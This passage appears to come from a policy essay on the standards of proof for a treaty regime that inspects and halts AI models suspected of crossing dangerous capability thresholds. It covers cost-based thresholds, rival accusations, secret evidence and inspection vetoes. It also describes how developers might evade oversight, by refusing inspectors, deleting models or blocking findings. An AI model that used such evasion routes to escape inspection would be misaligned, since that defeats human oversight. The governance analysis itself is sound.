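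In the hacking case, the bars were 10 per cent for a halt and 80 per cent for losing the licence. If a missed crossing by the virus model costs 99 units rather than nine, the bar for a halt falls to 1 per cent. If the disgrace raises the cost of wrongly taking away the licence from 36 units to 81, and the cost of failing to punish a guilty developer stays at nine, the bar for that penalty rises to 90 per cent. (It would stay at 80 if failing to punish became worse in the same proportion.)

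If a treaty copied "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation" from the Code, the arbitrators would have to decide whether seriousness raises or lowers the standard of proof. The developer would argue that a grave charge requires stronger proof, and the inspector would argue that a grave danger justifies acting on weaker proof. Both arguments have merit, so the clause should require more certainty to punish a grave violation and less to contain a grave danger.

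### Separating the finding from the penalty

A tribunal that must choose between a ruinous penalty and a complete acquittal may adjust its view of the facts to get the result it prefers. One way to prevent this is to have technical experts decide how likely a crossing is, and a different body decide what to do about it. A 40 per cent likelihood, for example, would justify keeping the model halted but not fining the developer.

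The separation also makes it possible to consider fault. A careful company may train a dangerous model by accident, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. Stopping the model makes sense whether or not the company was careless, because the danger is the same. A heavy fine makes more sense if the company ignored warnings, skipped tests or hid the results.

Experts may resist putting percentages on their conclusions, and a published figure of 40 per cent could ruin a developer's reputation before anyone had proved a violation. Broad bands such as "possible", "probable" and "highly probable" would be easier for experts to use, if the treaty defined them. The damage to reputation is harder to avoid. The authority could keep its early estimates confidential unless it had to warn the public, but people would probably guess the reason if a well-known product became unavailable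 for a month.

### Accusations by rivals

The United States and China are the countries best placed to investigate AI developers, and they are each other's main competitors. An American official who accuses a Chinese laboratory may be sincerely worried, or may want to slow it down and look at its methods. A low standard of proof makes it easier to use accusations for competitive advantage.

An accusation from a rival is weak evidence. Suppose a rival government would accuse a developer in 90 per cent of cases where there had been a crossing and in 30 per cent of cases where there had not. The accusation is then three times as likely if it is true. If the authority had thought a crossing was 1 per cent likely, the accusation should raise that to about 3 per cent, which is too low for a halt even if the standard of proof is only 10 per cent. If the rival would have made the accusation whether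 or not there had been a crossing, it adds nothing. The authority should therefore act on material it can check for itself, such as computer logs, test results or a whistleblower's documents.

The institute's draft has some protection against abuse. It normally allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, the inspected country has to approve the inspectors, and every member of the Executive Council has to agree to the inspection. This last rule protects the United States and China far better than anyone else, because each can veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft makes no exception for a council member that is itself under suspicion, so either country could block a finding against itself whatever the standard of proof.

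The draft models its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. That rule offers less protection against frivolous requests in order to make it harder for a powerful country to shield itself. The convention's rule seems the better choice for a treaty that depends on mutual suspicion between two governments.

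### Evidence the developer cannot see

Much of the evidence about a secret AI project would come from intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues refer to the "third party rule", under which an agency that receives shared information may not pass it on without the supplying agency's permission. Their draft guarantees the American and Chinese governments, but not other members, access to everything the technical body knows. Article IV of another version of the text, from *If Anyone Builds It*, keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless the technical body finds a violation, in which case the body must give every member enough information to judge for itself. This check is useful, but it comes after the finding and is for member governments, not the accused developer.

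A developer that cannot see the evidence cannot point out that the agency tested an old version or mistook a weather model for a hacking tool. The tribunal may feel sure only because nobody could challenge the evidence. A higher standard of proof does not solve this, since a fabricated document can be completely convincing. In security cases, British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers who can see secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must still receive enough information to answer the case against them.

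Secret evidence is easier to deal with in AI capability cases than in most security cases, because inspectors can often replace it with their own test. They might use an intelligence report to choose which model to test, but the tribunal can then rely on the test and ignore the report. The developer can see the instructions, tools and results, and repeat the test. Some details, such as a working attack on hospital computers, may have to stay out of the published decision, but that doesn't justify hiding them from the developer whose model produced them.

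Secret evidence alone should therefore be enough to justify an inspection or, in an emergency, a short halt, but never a lasting penalty. The panel in skier Andrus Veerpalu's case was similarly strict about test results without laboratory records.

### What a treaty clause would have to settle

The clause must first identify the accused. A treaty binds governments, so a finding may be against the country that failed to stop a developer, the developer itself, or both. The country could be responsible for any crossing on its territory, as Russia's anti-doping agency was for data it did not control. That responsibility would give governments a reason to supervise their companies, but a finding against a country should not count as proof that a particular company was at fault.

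The clause then has to say who must prove each fact, to what standard and with what result. If the cost estimates above are roughly right, it could look like this:

| What is at issue | Who must prove it | Standard | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site or model needs inspection | Authority | Reasonable grounds, based on material it can check | Access and testing |
| A crossing is a serious possibility | Authority | About 10 per cent | One-month halt, renewable after further tests |
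| A large new model is below the threshold | Developer | About 90 per cent, using approved tests | Permission to release it |
| An approved test is unsound | Developer | Balance of probabilities | The authority must prove its case without the test |
| The model crossed the threshold and the developer was at fault | Authority | Comfortable satisfaction, about 80 per cent for the whole charge | Fine or loss of licence |
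| Someone committed a crime | National prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |

The presumption that approved tests are sound works like the Code's presumption about decision limits. The presumption about tests should apply only if the authority has published enough information for outsiders to check the test's design and error rate. The Code's rule on laboratory mistakes could apply to inspectors who depart from the approved procedure.

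Refusing an inspection needs its own rule, because guilty developers would all refuse if the penalty were lighter than the one for crossing the capability threshold. A treaty could make it a violation to lock out inspectors or delete a model before they arrive, as the Code does with refused doping tests. The authority would have to prove the refusal or deletion to comfortable satisfaction, which is much easier than proving what the missing model could do. A developer that lost its records in a fire should be able to say so and offer other evidence.

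The clause also has to allow for better testing methods. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. An unchanged model that passed every approved test one year might therefore cross the threshold the next. The authority should be able to halt the model on the new evidence, just as CAS used WADA's 2014 limits to judge a sample from 2011. But a developer that relied on a proper test should not lose its licence because someone later invented a better one, unless the developer knew about the improvement and did not disclose it.
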